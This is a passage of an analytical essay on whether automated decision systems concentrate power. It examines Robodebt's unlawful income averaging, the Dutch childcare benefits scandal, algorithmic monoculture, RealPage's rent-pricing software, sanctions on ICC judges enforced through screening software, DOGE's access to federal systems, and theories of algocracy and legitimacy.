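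Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by taking the employer's figure as correct unless the person could disprove it, sometimes with payslips more than five years old. By law, entitlement depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but employers reported a total for a longer period, often the whole year. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the mismatch, or agreed that the total was right, as it often was, the program divided the total evenly among the fortnights. Nobody warned people that agreeing could create a debt.

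A simplified example with invented benefit rates shows how. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other half. She truthfully reports no earnings while she is on benefit. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the program spreads over 26 fortnights:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. The program calculates that she should have lost A$425 in every fortnight on benefit:

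0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$425

That makes a debt of A$5,525 over 13 fortnights, which the scheme's 10% penalty raises to about A$6,078, although she owes nothing. The averaging also understates her earnings while she was working, but she claimed no benefit then, so the two errors don't cancel out.

Averaging would have given the right answer for anyone with steady pay all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote an expert report for the commission, explained in The Conversation that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. People who move in and out of work are also the most likely to need benefits, so the rule was applied most often to the people for whom it was least accurate.

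The program was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Staff had already reviewed roughly 60,000 files from those years, so the plan was about fourteen times as large. By late 2016 the system could reportedly issue 20,000 notices a week, as many as staff had reviewed in a year. The designers left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people into replying online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could have expected to decide most cases by averaging.

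### Who approved it and who stopped it

Employees of the Department of Human Services devised the scheme. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be lawful, and its policy staff warned that the debts might be wrong. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February and authorised further work. By early March the proposal for cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said no legislation was needed. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

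The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that Morrison had "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" to ensure that cabinet was properly informed, as The New Daily (2023) reported. She also accepted that his department should have told him about the legal problems. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cleared him and three others of corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It referred neither for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

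These findings partly support Bovens and Zouridis, because the people who drafted the rule had more influence over it than the cabinet members who formally approved it. But the important drafters were senior administrators, and the programmers who wrote the code barely appear in the account. "Designers" therefore has to include anyone who decides what the code should do.

The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law. Victoria Legal Aid announced a court challenge in February 2019. That September, the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November, the government accepted court orders to that effect and stopped raising debts from averages alone. By then, the unlawful rule had been in full automated use for about three years, and in pilots before that.

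In May 2020 the government promised to refund 470,000 debts, then estimated at A$721 million. The following year the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement that it valued at about A$1.87 billion. Most of that was refunds of money wrongly taken and cancellation of debts wrongly claimed, and only about A$112 million was compensation. In October 2022 a new government dropped the cases of 197,000 people still under review. Lawyers later reopened the settlement using evidence from the royal commission, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. By the agency's figures, the scheme had cost A$606 million to run by September 2019 and recovered A$785 million. That left A$179 million before refunds, far less than the A$1.1 billion its designers had expected from the first three years of records alone.

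In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, officials handled many of the cases themselves, but this did not prevent a national error, because most of them followed the same harsh policy. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to select applications for checking, and the model gave people without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. Officials examined the selected files by hand. When they found a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, they often demanded the whole year's benefit back. They believed the law required this, and the highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and some lost their homes. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament itself and the courts, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

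### An illustration with 10,000 cases

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between one program and many officials. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit, and each decision-maker, whether a program or an official, has a 5% chance of applying an unlawful rule that wrongs everyone whose case it decides. In one version, 100 officials decide 100 cases each and make their mistakes independently. In the other, one program decides every case.

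The expected number of wrong decisions is the same, 5% of 10,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically strays from that average, is

cases per decision-maker × √(number of decision-makers × 0.05 × 0.95)

| | 100 independent officials | One program |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong decisions | 500 | 500 |
| Standard deviation | about 218 | about 2,179 |
| Chance that nobody is wronged | 0.6% | 95% |
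| Chance that everybody is wronged | practically zero | 5% |
| People who must apply the unlawful rule to wrong everybody | 100 | 1 |

The officials almost always wrong at least one person, while the program usually wrongs nobody but occasionally wrongs everyone. On average the two do equal harm. If careful legal checks cut the program's risk of error to 1%, it would wrong 100 people on average, so an agency that wanted to minimise mistakes might reasonably choose the program.

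It is also generous to assume that officials' mistakes are independent, since officials share manuals, training and managers. If the correlation between any two officials' mistakes were 0.1, the standard deviation would rise from 218 to about 720. The correlation must have been much higher in the Dutch case. The last row of the table matters most for the concentration premise because it covers deliberate choices as well as mistakes. Someone who wants to wrong all 10,000 people has to win over 100 officials if officials make the decisions, but only one person who can change the program if software makes them. Better legal checks would reduce that danger only if the same person couldn't bypass them.

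### When separate organisations use the same algorithm

Organisations with no common management can still make correlated decisions if they use the same algorithm. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed what they called *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, as farms may rely on one crop. Suppose two firms hire from the same applicants, one after the other. Each has a reason to adopt the shared algorithm because it is more accurate than the firm's own judgement. But if the algorithm underrates a strong applicant, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake, which a separate judgement might have caught. According to the summary in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), both firms may therefore hire weaker people than if they had used separate, less accurate methods. The model shows that this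 can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied the effect on applicants in 2022, calling it *outcome homogenisation*. They compared how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. If three lenders each refuse 20% of applicants and their refusals are unrelated, 0.8% of applicants will be refused by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If 4% are refused by all three, that is five times the rate expected by chance. Some of that excess may be justified, since an applicant who can't repay one lender probably can't repay the others. But *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) treats the 2022 study as support for the "component sharing hypothesis", that systems built from the same data or underlying model are more likely to exclude the same people.

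Raghavan has since become one of the sceptics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without jobs if the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose two firms hire one person each from three candidates, and every possible ranking is equally likely. Any given candidate misses out in two of the six possible orders if the firms share a ranking, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of orders if they rank separately. The chance is one in three either way, though the person who misses out may differ.

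This answer is good for jobs but weaker for loans and benefits. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms would get more people hired if every firm hired anyone above a set score, but they object that this amounts to assuming more jobs. The supply of loans isn't fixed in the same way. A bank that refuses someone below its cutoff doesn't have to lend to somebody else instead, so a shared mistake can increase the total number of people refused. Robodebt also had no fixed number of debts to distribute.

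They are more persuaded by the argument that several algorithms hold more information than one. They suggest combining the algorithms into a single "ensemble", which could perform at least as well as using them separately, though they doubt this is practical. An ensemble might reduce errors, but it would not disperse power, because somebody would still decide which algorithms to include and how much weight to give each.

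Recent evidence suggests that how uniform automated decisions are depends heavily on the conditions in which they are made. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which language models choose between carriers. Their choices are almost uniform on the first day, but whether they stay that way depends on how prices, capacities and ratings respond. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examines programming contests and finds that AI coding assistants seem to standardise the style of code but not how entrants approach the problem. This evidence is a correlation, and contest entrants have unusual reasons to differ, so we can infer little from it about banks that buy the same credit model.

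Decisions can be similar without anyone being in charge of them. The Bommasani ratio would be high if a thousand lenders bought one company's scoring program, and that company's staff could change the outcome for everyone. The ratio could also be high if the lenders built separate programs from similar data, but then nobody would have that power, and the result would be closer to Stray's fear of a system without a ruler. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's 620 cutoff belongs with the first case, because the two companies could move it.

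### Is a written rule easier to correct?

The best argument for automation is that it puts the rules for decisions in writing, where people can check them. An auditor would have struggled to find the view that girls could sew their own clothes in a hundred officials' private judgements, but could find a rule that subtracted money for being female in a program. Hedden and Raghavan likewise argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove. Research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which Bovens and Zouridis cite, found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems supported them fully. Most errors occurred when the support was incomplete and officials trusted it too much, which is an argument against automating decisions only partly.

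Robodebt shows how quickly people can correct a program once they decide to. After the government conceded, it could identify the debts based on averaging and cancel them together. If hundreds of officials had made the same mistake for different private reasons, somebody would have had to reopen each file.

But people outside the agency can inspect a rule only if they can see it, and ministers could not inspect the averaging because a cabinet paper left it out. In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis proposed that agencies publish their decision trees and that parliaments review how software translated the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended opening business rules and algorithms to independent experts, providing a clear route to review, and giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Services Australia, the department's successor, reports that the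 government accepted the commission's recommendations "or accepted in principle", wording that leaves the government room to do little about some of them.

A second objection is that a few people have always set policy. Ministers gave orders to thousands of officials before computers, and an unlawful instruction could reach every office by post. On this view, automation only shortens the chain of command.

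The shorter chain still matters, because officials can refuse an order, question it, leak it or carry it out slowly, while a program applies a new threshold to the next case. Cost used to be a barrier too. At 20,000 reviews a year, the old staff would have needed more than 43 years to work through 866,857 cases. To go faster, the government would have had to hire and train many more people, each of whom might have noticed that the sums were wrong. Colleen Taylor, an employee who did notice, tried to raise her concerns inside the department in 2017, but the scheme didn't depend on her agreement and continued for more than two years.

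Officials will not always refuse to carry out a harmful policy. In 2015, before the online system existed, the department tested the scheme by having staff raise debts by hand from the same tax data. Dutch officials also enforced a ruinous policy by hand for years. Relying on many officials therefore protects people partly because some may have the courage to refuse, and partly because a large unlawful programme needs more labour and creates more witnesses when people carry it out.

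Even with automation, Robodebt needed a minister's signature, a cabinet committee's approval, and lawyers and managers who did not press their own department's warnings. Several of these people could have stopped it by telling the others what they knew. Together they were far fewer than the staff who would once have judged the cases, but they were spread across two departments with different legal opinions, and some of them had to mislead the rest. The people who set the rules decided hundreds of thousands of outcomes while nobody with authority over them looked closely, and they lost that power once the government's own senior lawyer examined the scheme.

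## Whether control of separate systems adds up to control of society

The unity premise is that the people who set the rules for such systems are one group, or could become one. The obvious objection is that different groups control different systems. The officials who ran Robodebt could raise debts against hundreds of thousands of people, but they couldn't refuse them mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which could make a mortgage harder to get, had no say over benefits.

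The systems that run credit scoring, benefits, trading and logistics have different owners with conflicting interests. One trading firm's profit is often another's loss. Health insurers use software to pay hospitals less, and hospitals use software to claim more. A lender that turns away good borrowers leaves them for its competitors. These owners sue one another, and governments regulate and fine them. Governments are divided too. In the Robodebt case, two Australian departments disagreed about the law, and the courts had power over both. On this view, control is split among many small groups, none of which controls society. Even if the present owners automated every remaining decision, there would be as many rival rule-setters as before.

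A defender of the premise must answer this objection by showing how one group could direct systems it doesn't own, or take over an organisation that owns many. Competitors might all let one vendor make the same decision for them. A government might act through a *chokepoint*, a service that many others depend on and cannot quickly replace, such as a payment network or a cloud provider. A small team might take over a state's computer systems. All three have happened on a limited scale.

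### Competing landlords with one pricing program

The Texas company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, many of whom compete for the same tenants. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's three pricing products used confidential data from those landlords' record-keeping programs, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage's models predicted how likely prospective tenants were to apply and existing tenants were to renew, and the software used these predictions to recommend rents.

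Fixed rules could override the models. The software calculated a price floor and a price ceiling from competitors' data, and the department alleged that its recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. Another rule raised the recommended rent once a building had reached its target occupancy. Landlords could reject recommendations but could also set the software to accept them automatically, and RealPage's advisers monitored how closely landlords followed the recommendations.

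An example with invented numbers illustrates how a shared program could make rivals act as one. Suppose two landlords own similar buildings, and the number of flats each one lets depends on both rents:

flats let = 360 − 0.2 × own rent + 0.04 × rival's rent

If costs don't depend on how many flats they let, each landlord wants the highest possible revenue.

| | Monthly rent | Flats let | Monthly revenue |
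|---|---|---|---|
| Each sets the best rent for itself | $1,000 each | 200 each | $200,000 each |
| Only landlord A raises the rent | A $1,125, B $1,000 | A 175, B 205 | A $196,875, B $205,000 |
| Both charge the rent that maximises their combined revenue | $1,125 each | 180 each | $202,500 each |

Neither landlord gains by raising the rent alone. Even if both charge $1,125, either can earn another $2,500 by going back to $1,000, so competition tends to pull the rent down. A program that recommends $1,125 to both keeps the rent there for as long as they follow it, and they never need to speak to each other. Each tenant then pays $125 more a month, and 40 more flats stand empty.

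The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that it had done something similar with real landlords. They accused it of unlawfully sharing confidential data, aligning competitors' rents and monopolising the market for such software, of which it had about 80%. The complaint cited a RealPage executive who told a landlord that competitors' data might justify "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for the day". One landlord said of the product, "That's classic price fixing". The federal case against RealPage was settled without a trial, so these remain allegations.

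The best independent evidence comes from the economists Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), who compared buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. Pricing software might help landlords coordinate, or it might innocently react faster to the market. Faster reactions should mean lower rents in a recession, and buildings with the software did cut their rents relative to others in 2008–10, then raised them in the recovery. But where more of the neighbouring buildings used the same program, its users charged more and let fewer flats. Faster reactions alone can't produce that pattern, although changes in local costs might. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore fitted a model of tenants' demand in ten cities and tested whether the rents better matched landlords seeking profit jointly or separately. The results favoured joint profit-seeking among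 users of the same program, but they found no significant evidence of it between users of rival programs.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each of 4.2 million flats. They say that they did not observe anyone coordinating and cannot judge whether the conduct was legal. The amount is also uncertain, since their slides dated the same month gave $53. White House economists had earlier put the cost at $70, though they too considered a housing shortage the main reason for high rents, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024). RealPage replied that this estimate wrongly assumed that all property managers were setting coordinated rents, according to Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Atlanta renters* (2024). Pooled information can also change prices without collusion.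 Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues set out to test this possibility in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026).

The settlement, which the Justice Department filed in November 2025, bars RealPage from using competing landlords' confidential data when its software recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Its existing models must not distinguish areas smaller than a state. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the agreement lasts seven, although the government can end it after four. Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026.

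RealPage paid the federal government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Newsday. Bisnow reports that RealPage told customers it already complied with nearly all the terms, so the settlement may have changed little. Private lawsuits cost the industry more. In October 2026 a court approved nearly $360 million for renters who had sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Other cases continue, including one by the District of Columbia. A judge has cancelled the trial date in that case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

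RealPage is the clearest case of automation itself creating joint control. Staff with telephones could not have collected every landlord's new leases and turned them into daily prices for millions of flats. A small group designed the software, but they depended on landlords who had chosen it to make money and could drop it. Greystar, one of the largest landlords, agreed to stop using RealPage to set rents in a settlement with several states, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Coordination also seems not to have extended beyond the users of each program. When RealPage bought its main rival in 2017, more than 95% of adopters became its customers, but the two programs kept separate data, and Calder-Wang and Kim found no clear evidence that their users then priced as one group. Coordinating landlords with banks and welfare offices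 would be much harder than coordinating the users of one vendor's two products.

### Judges cut off from payments and bookings

A chokepoint can affect many parts of a person's life at once. The International Criminal Court, of which the United States is not a member, tries people accused of crimes such as genocide and war crimes. In November 2024 its judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people who helped the court pursue Americans or citizens of allied countries. By the end of 2025 his administration had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors.

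Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* in November 2025 that American companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within hours of his making it. Some banks outside the United States also close the accounts of people under sanctions, he said, and most European cards run on American payment networks. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, told the Associated Press that she had lost her credit cards, that e-books she had bought had disappeared from her device, and that Amazon's voice assistant had stopped responding to her.

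Companies apply sanctions largely through software. The US Treasury publishes a list of people with whom Americans may not do business. A company's program scores how closely each customer's name matches the names on the list, and blocks or flags any customer who scores above a threshold the company chooses. A low threshold catches misspellings but also stops innocent people with similar names. The Treasury can fine a company even if it didn't know it was serving someone on the list, so the company has good reason to set the threshold low and refuse doubtful cases.

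But the main cause of what happened to the judges was the president's order, not automated screening. American companies would have had to close the accounts even without the software, though they would have done so more slowly and missed some. The software would have let the judges through if the president had not issued the order. Screening does help to explain why the sanctions reached small things such as a hotel room and an electronic book, which few officials would have thought to look for, though the speed of Expedia's cancellation suggests an automatic check but doesn't prove one. European banks that American law did not bind acted instead out of fear of losing access to dollars and American business.

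Only a president and a few officials chose the names. Their power came from the law and from American companies' dominance of payments and online services. Courts limited that power only slightly. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine, citing free speech, stopped the government from penalising two American human-rights advocates for working with the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, but the ruling did not restore any of the sanctioned judges' accounts. Guillou urged the European Union to use a law that can forbid its companies to obey foreign sanctions, but it had not done so by the end of 2025. The next president could also lift the sanctions, as Joe Biden did in 2021 with those Trump had imposed on an earlier prosecutor.

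The sanctions made the judges' lives much harder but did not give the United States control of the court. On 15 December 2025 the court's appeals judges rejected an Israeli challenge to the investigation, and three days later the United States sanctioned two of the judges in the majority. A government that controls a chokepoint can punish people for their decisions, which may frighten others, but those people may still refuse to decide as it wants.

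### A small team inside the government's systems

Taking over a state's own systems avoids part of that difficulty, because the state already combines payments, taxes, benefits and personnel records under one authority. On 20 January 2025, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which despite its name was not a department. He ordered agencies to give its staff "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. Elon Musk was its public leader, although the White House told a court that he had no formal authority over it. In March Musk said it had just over a hundred people.

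One of DOGE's first targets was the Treasury bureau that makes roughly nine-tenths of federal payments, or more than a billion payments a year. Another agency certifies that a payment is due, and the bureau normally checks the request and pays without judging whether the payment is wise. Anyone who could change this process could therefore stop money that Congress had approved for almost any purpose. David Lebryk, the senior career official there, left at the end of January after resisting requests for access. Marko Elez, a 25-year-old engineer, received access to several payment systems and their source code. The Treasury described his access as read-only, but later told a court that it had mistakenly given him brief permission to change data in one system and had found no sign that he used it. DOGE-linked staff also helped with a process for flagging foreign-aid payments so that officials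 could review them before the money went out.

At the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, DOGE staff gained access to systems holding records on millions of current and former employees. A new email system let the office reach almost the whole civilian workforce without going through each agency. On 28 January the office sent about two million people an offer to resign and keep their pay until September. This required only a list of addresses and the authority to use it, not advanced AI. Roughly 75,000 people had accepted by mid-February, and many more did later.

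The administration argued that DOGE was looking for waste and fraud and modernising old software, and that its staff were government employees who needed the data for their work. Large organisations give auditors and engineers broad access, and the Treasury's payments had weaknesses, including missing information about what some were for. Critics replied that the staff had received access before anyone had properly vetted or trained them. Nineteen states sued, fearing that the Treasury would expose people's bank details. Five former Treasury secretaries, all of whom had served Democratic presidents, warned in the *New York Times* that political appointees might use the payment system to withhold money that Congress had already approved.

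Courts disagreed over DOGE's access to federal systems and records. In February 2025 Judge Jeannette Vargas in New York barred DOGE staff from the Treasury's payment systems, finding that the department had acted too hastily, but she later let them back in once they had completed training and vetting. In a separate case in June, the Supreme Court allowed DOGE staff to see Social Security records while the litigation continued. Three days later Judge Denise Cote found that the personnel office had probably broken privacy law. In August a federal appeals court overturned another judge's order protecting records at the Treasury, the personnel office and the Education Department. By the end of the summer, judges had slowed DOGE and imposed conditions on it but had not kept it out.

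Politics limited DOGE more. In March Trump told his cabinet that they, not Musk, were in charge of their departments' staff, and Musk left at the end of May. Scott Kupor, the director of the personnel office, told Reuters in November that DOGE no longer existed as a "centralized entity". Trump's original order had set an end date of 4 July 2026 for DOGE's temporary organisation. Some of its staff had by then moved to permanent jobs in other agencies, so they did not necessarily lose their access when the organisation ended.

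Oversight also depended on information that judges did not have. In January 2026 government lawyers corrected their earlier statements to the court in the Social Security case. They disclosed that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. One employee had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to examine voter rolls for fraud. The lawyers had no evidence that the group received the agency's data. Still, the agreement shows how people with access to one system might try to use it for a different purpose, and control of several systems would make such use possible.

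Central computer systems helped so few people reach so much of the government. A hundred people could not have searched paper files in every agency without help from thousands of clerks. But they got into the systems because the president had told officials to let them in, not because they had found a way past the software's controls. DOGE's most drastic effects, such as mass dismissals and cancelled contracts, also needed the signatures of agency heads. Its power came from one elected official, who took much of it back within months.

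### Does concentrated power keep growing?

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) gives a reason to expect more unity in future. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero and the people who produce it struggle to earn a return. Companies that can collect and process information on a large scale capture most of its value instead. AI makes that processing cheaper, and merging two large collections makes both more useful, so Vincent, Prewitt and Li see no natural limit to how concentrated the market could become. They call the extreme a "capital singularity", in which a few actors, or even one, hold most financial, informational and market power.

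RealPage fits part of this account, because each landlord who joined added data that made the software more attractive to the next. But the paper argues for a position and does not measure how far concentration has gone or will go. The authors doubt that regulation can keep up with companies that have so much political influence. The RealPage settlement is modest evidence that it can, though it came three years after renters began to sue. The authors propose that journalists, researchers and other producers bargain jointly over the use of their work, and that governments clarify that competition law permits this. Joint bargaining would unite the weaker side of the market, but it is also the kind of coordination that competition law exists to restrain.

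Even a great concentration of power would not determine how bad the result was or how long it lasted. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list concentrated power among the systemic risks of AI, but they distinguish catastrophes from which humanity could recover from permanent losses, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a stricter standard, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way to get it back. Handing over decisions does not by itself meet that standard, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace a system and institutions that can change the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki do accept Suarez's starting point that limited systems can be hard to control when organisations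 use them widely or connect them to important decisions.

Suarez's conclusion would hold if a group ran a society for thirty years, even if its members' grandchildren lost power, but not if the group had control only for a moment. In the American cases, courts, elections or a president's change of mind could undo the control people gained. Those cases also involved people who already held office or competed in a market. Coups aided by far more capable AI might not depend on such people, but an argument about ordinary bots doesn't cover them.

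DOGE comes closest to the unity premise, because one small group gained access to payment, personnel and benefit systems that different agencies had run separately. But it had no power of its own, did not control private systems, and did not have enough time to make either unnecessary. A government could fill some of these gaps by using its own systems together and pressuring the companies that run private chokepoints. One-party states have gone further, since the ruling party can direct both ministries and companies, but those parties generally won power through armies and party members before they had the software.

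## What it means to be left without consequential decisions

The exclusion premise is that people outside the controlling group cannot overrule it, move out of its reach or vote it out. If they could do any of these things, Suarez's warning would not apply, even if the group directed every ministry and company. Testing the premise requires some care with the word "consequential", because recent laws on automated decisions use it in almost the opposite sense to Suarez.

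### Decisions about people and decisions by people

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which regulates automated decisions, defines a consequential decision as one "made about a consumer" that affects access to things like a job, a loan, a home or medical care. In Suarez's sense, the person makes the decision instead. Someone might do so alone, by leaving a job, or with others, as a voter, an official or an employee.

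A change can lead to better decisions about a person while leaving that person with fewer decisions to make. Suppose a city has twenty housing officers who let its flats according to priorities that an elected tenants' committee sets each year. Ana sits on the committee and is waiting for a larger flat, but her officer dislikes single mothers and keeps moving her file to the bottom of the pile. The city then buys a program that ranks applicants by overcrowding, income and time on the list. It ignores marital status, and Ana gets her flat within four months. But the company that sells the program decides how much each factor counts, so the city abolishes the committee.

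The decision about Ana is now fairer, but she has lost her say in how the city houses everyone else. A regulator who examined only how applicants are treated would record an improvement. The officers, including the one who treated Ana badly, have also lost the power to decide. That loss can matter to the public too. *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with one another and can resist from within.

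### What algocracy means

The sociologist A. Aneesh developed the idea of *algocracy* in the early 2000s, while studying programmers in India who worked online for American companies. He contrasted it with two older ways of organising people: markets, where prices limit what people can do, and bureaucracies, where laws and regulations do. In an algocracy, algorithms set the limits. For example, nobody orders a user to fill in a required field on an online form, but the user can't continue while it is blank.

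The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), applied the term to government. He did not mean that computers would seize power, and he used the word neutrally, since such systems can do a great deal of good. His concern was legitimacy, the property that a public body's decisions need if it is to have rightful authority to coerce people. The argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
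2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for either.
3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Someone who cares only about results will reject the first premise. Danaher replies that good results are not enough, because a court could reach accurate verdicts by treating witnesses cruelly. He also thinks a fair procedure is not enough if it plainly leads to bad decisions.

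Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon warehouses, where a program assigns each item to any free shelf space. Workers know why the company does this, but they can't find anything without the program's directions. He fears that public decisions could become just as opaque, as systems that are easy to follow give way to ones that nobody can follow. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, he thinks citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, even if they don't understand every detail. Just knowing what the program does would not be enough.

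Danaher gives three reasons why software is hard to understand: companies and governments keep it secret, machine learning produces rules that even its programmers can't explain, and programs interact with other programs. Only secrecy applies to much of the software in Suarez's argument. A lender can explain a scorecard to an applicant, and Robodebt's averaging is just division by 26. When people can't understand rules this simple, it is usually because somebody has chosen not to show them. That makes the problem easier to solve than Danaher suggests, but it also lets rule-setters keep people from understanding the rules without any advanced technology.

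### Resistance, accommodation and the replies

The writer Evgeny Morozov urged people to resist such systems by politicising and sabotaging them. Danaher doubts that this is practical, because data collection is now so common that people stop noticing it. He also thinks too much would be lost. An understaffed tax agency would lose a good way of finding evaders, and electricity grids would use renewable power less efficiently. Resistance could even make procedures less fair. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argued that automation protects minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that a privileged majority may prefer human officials because it expects them to be lenient with people like itself. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, since programmers can build their own biases into software, but he accepts that any gain in fairness has to be weighed against the loss of participation.

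The other response is to keep the algorithms and find some way for people to remain involved. Danaher considers four proposals and finds that none is enough alone:

- *Human review* fails if nobody can interpret the program. If only experts can, power passes to them.
- *Enhancing people's minds*, with drugs or implants, would have to go far beyond present human abilities to keep up with the most complex systems.
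- *Sousveillance*, in which citizens record the officials who watch them, yields evidence of how an official behaved but doesn't explain the program's reasoning.
- *Personal software* could help people understand the systems that judge them, but large organisations hold most of the data, and most people would need somebody else to build the software.

Personal software looks more useful than it did in 2016. Someone refused a loan can now ask a chatbot to explain the refusal letter and draft an appeal, though the chatbot can't reveal a formula the lender has kept secret. Danaher thought combining enhancement with a legal right to review might work, but doubted the technology would arrive in time.

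Other philosophers have questioned how much understanding legitimacy requires. In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) considers the argument in light of research on what voters and policymakers know. He accepts that the threat to legitimacy has troubling implications for social justice, but he finds good reasons for governments to use algorithms. The research is a problem for Danaher because if a decision is illegitimate whenever the people it affects can't explain it, much of ordinary tax law is illegitimate too.

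*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) objects on different grounds. It argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that an algorithm doesn't seem to have duties in the relevant sense. This may be a problem for Danaher, but it does little to help the rulers Suarez feared, because they are humans who choose the rules and have duties whether or not their software does. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without drawing on the political philosophy about it, and so confuse it with qualities such as fairness or accuracy. Even if the program in Ana's city were perfectly fair and accurate, the city might still have had no right to abolish her committee.

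### Two towns with equal services

An imagined comparison of two towns helps to separate understanding from power. The towns have equally good schools, equally clean streets and the same taxes. In one, a program that nobody in the town understands allocates the budget, and the residents cannot change or remove it. In the other, a council that meets in a distant city allocates the budget. It publishes its reasons in technical reports that hardly anyone reads, but the residents can vote it out every four years.

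Someone who judges government purely by results has no reason to prefer one town over the other. Both fall short of Danaher's standard, because few residents of either could explain why the library closes on Thursdays. Most people would probably still rather live under the council, and the only obvious reason is the vote.

Changing the details of the example supports this. If residents of the software town could vote every four years to replace the program, their town would have much the same advantage over a dictatorship as the council's town. If the council cancelled elections, publishing its reports would do little to make up for that. Understanding the program still matters, because voters who can't tell what it is doing won't know when to replace it. The example also assumes that the towns' services are equal. In practice, a council that fears losing an election has a reason to mend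 the roads that the owners of a program residents can't remove don't have.

### Did most people ever decide anything?

In a 2008 comment on Soob, an anonymous viewer of Suarez's talk suggested that most people never made decisions of any consequence. If that is true, software cannot have taken such decisions away from them.

The sociologist Robert Michels made a strong case for this low baseline in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied European socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, because their commitment to equality should have made them the least likely to produce an elite, yet they still produced one. A large party can't gather all its members every time it needs to act, so it appoints full-time officials. The officials become better informed than the members, control the party's newspapers and money, and grow used to their positions. Most members are content to leave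 the work to them. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy, and it operated through ordinary office equipment and committee meetings.

More recently, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002. It compared what the government did with the opinions of people on middle incomes, the opinions of people richer than 90% of the population, and the positions of major interest groups. Middle-income opinion seemed to matter when considered alone, but its estimated influence fell almost to zero once the analysis accounted for the other two.

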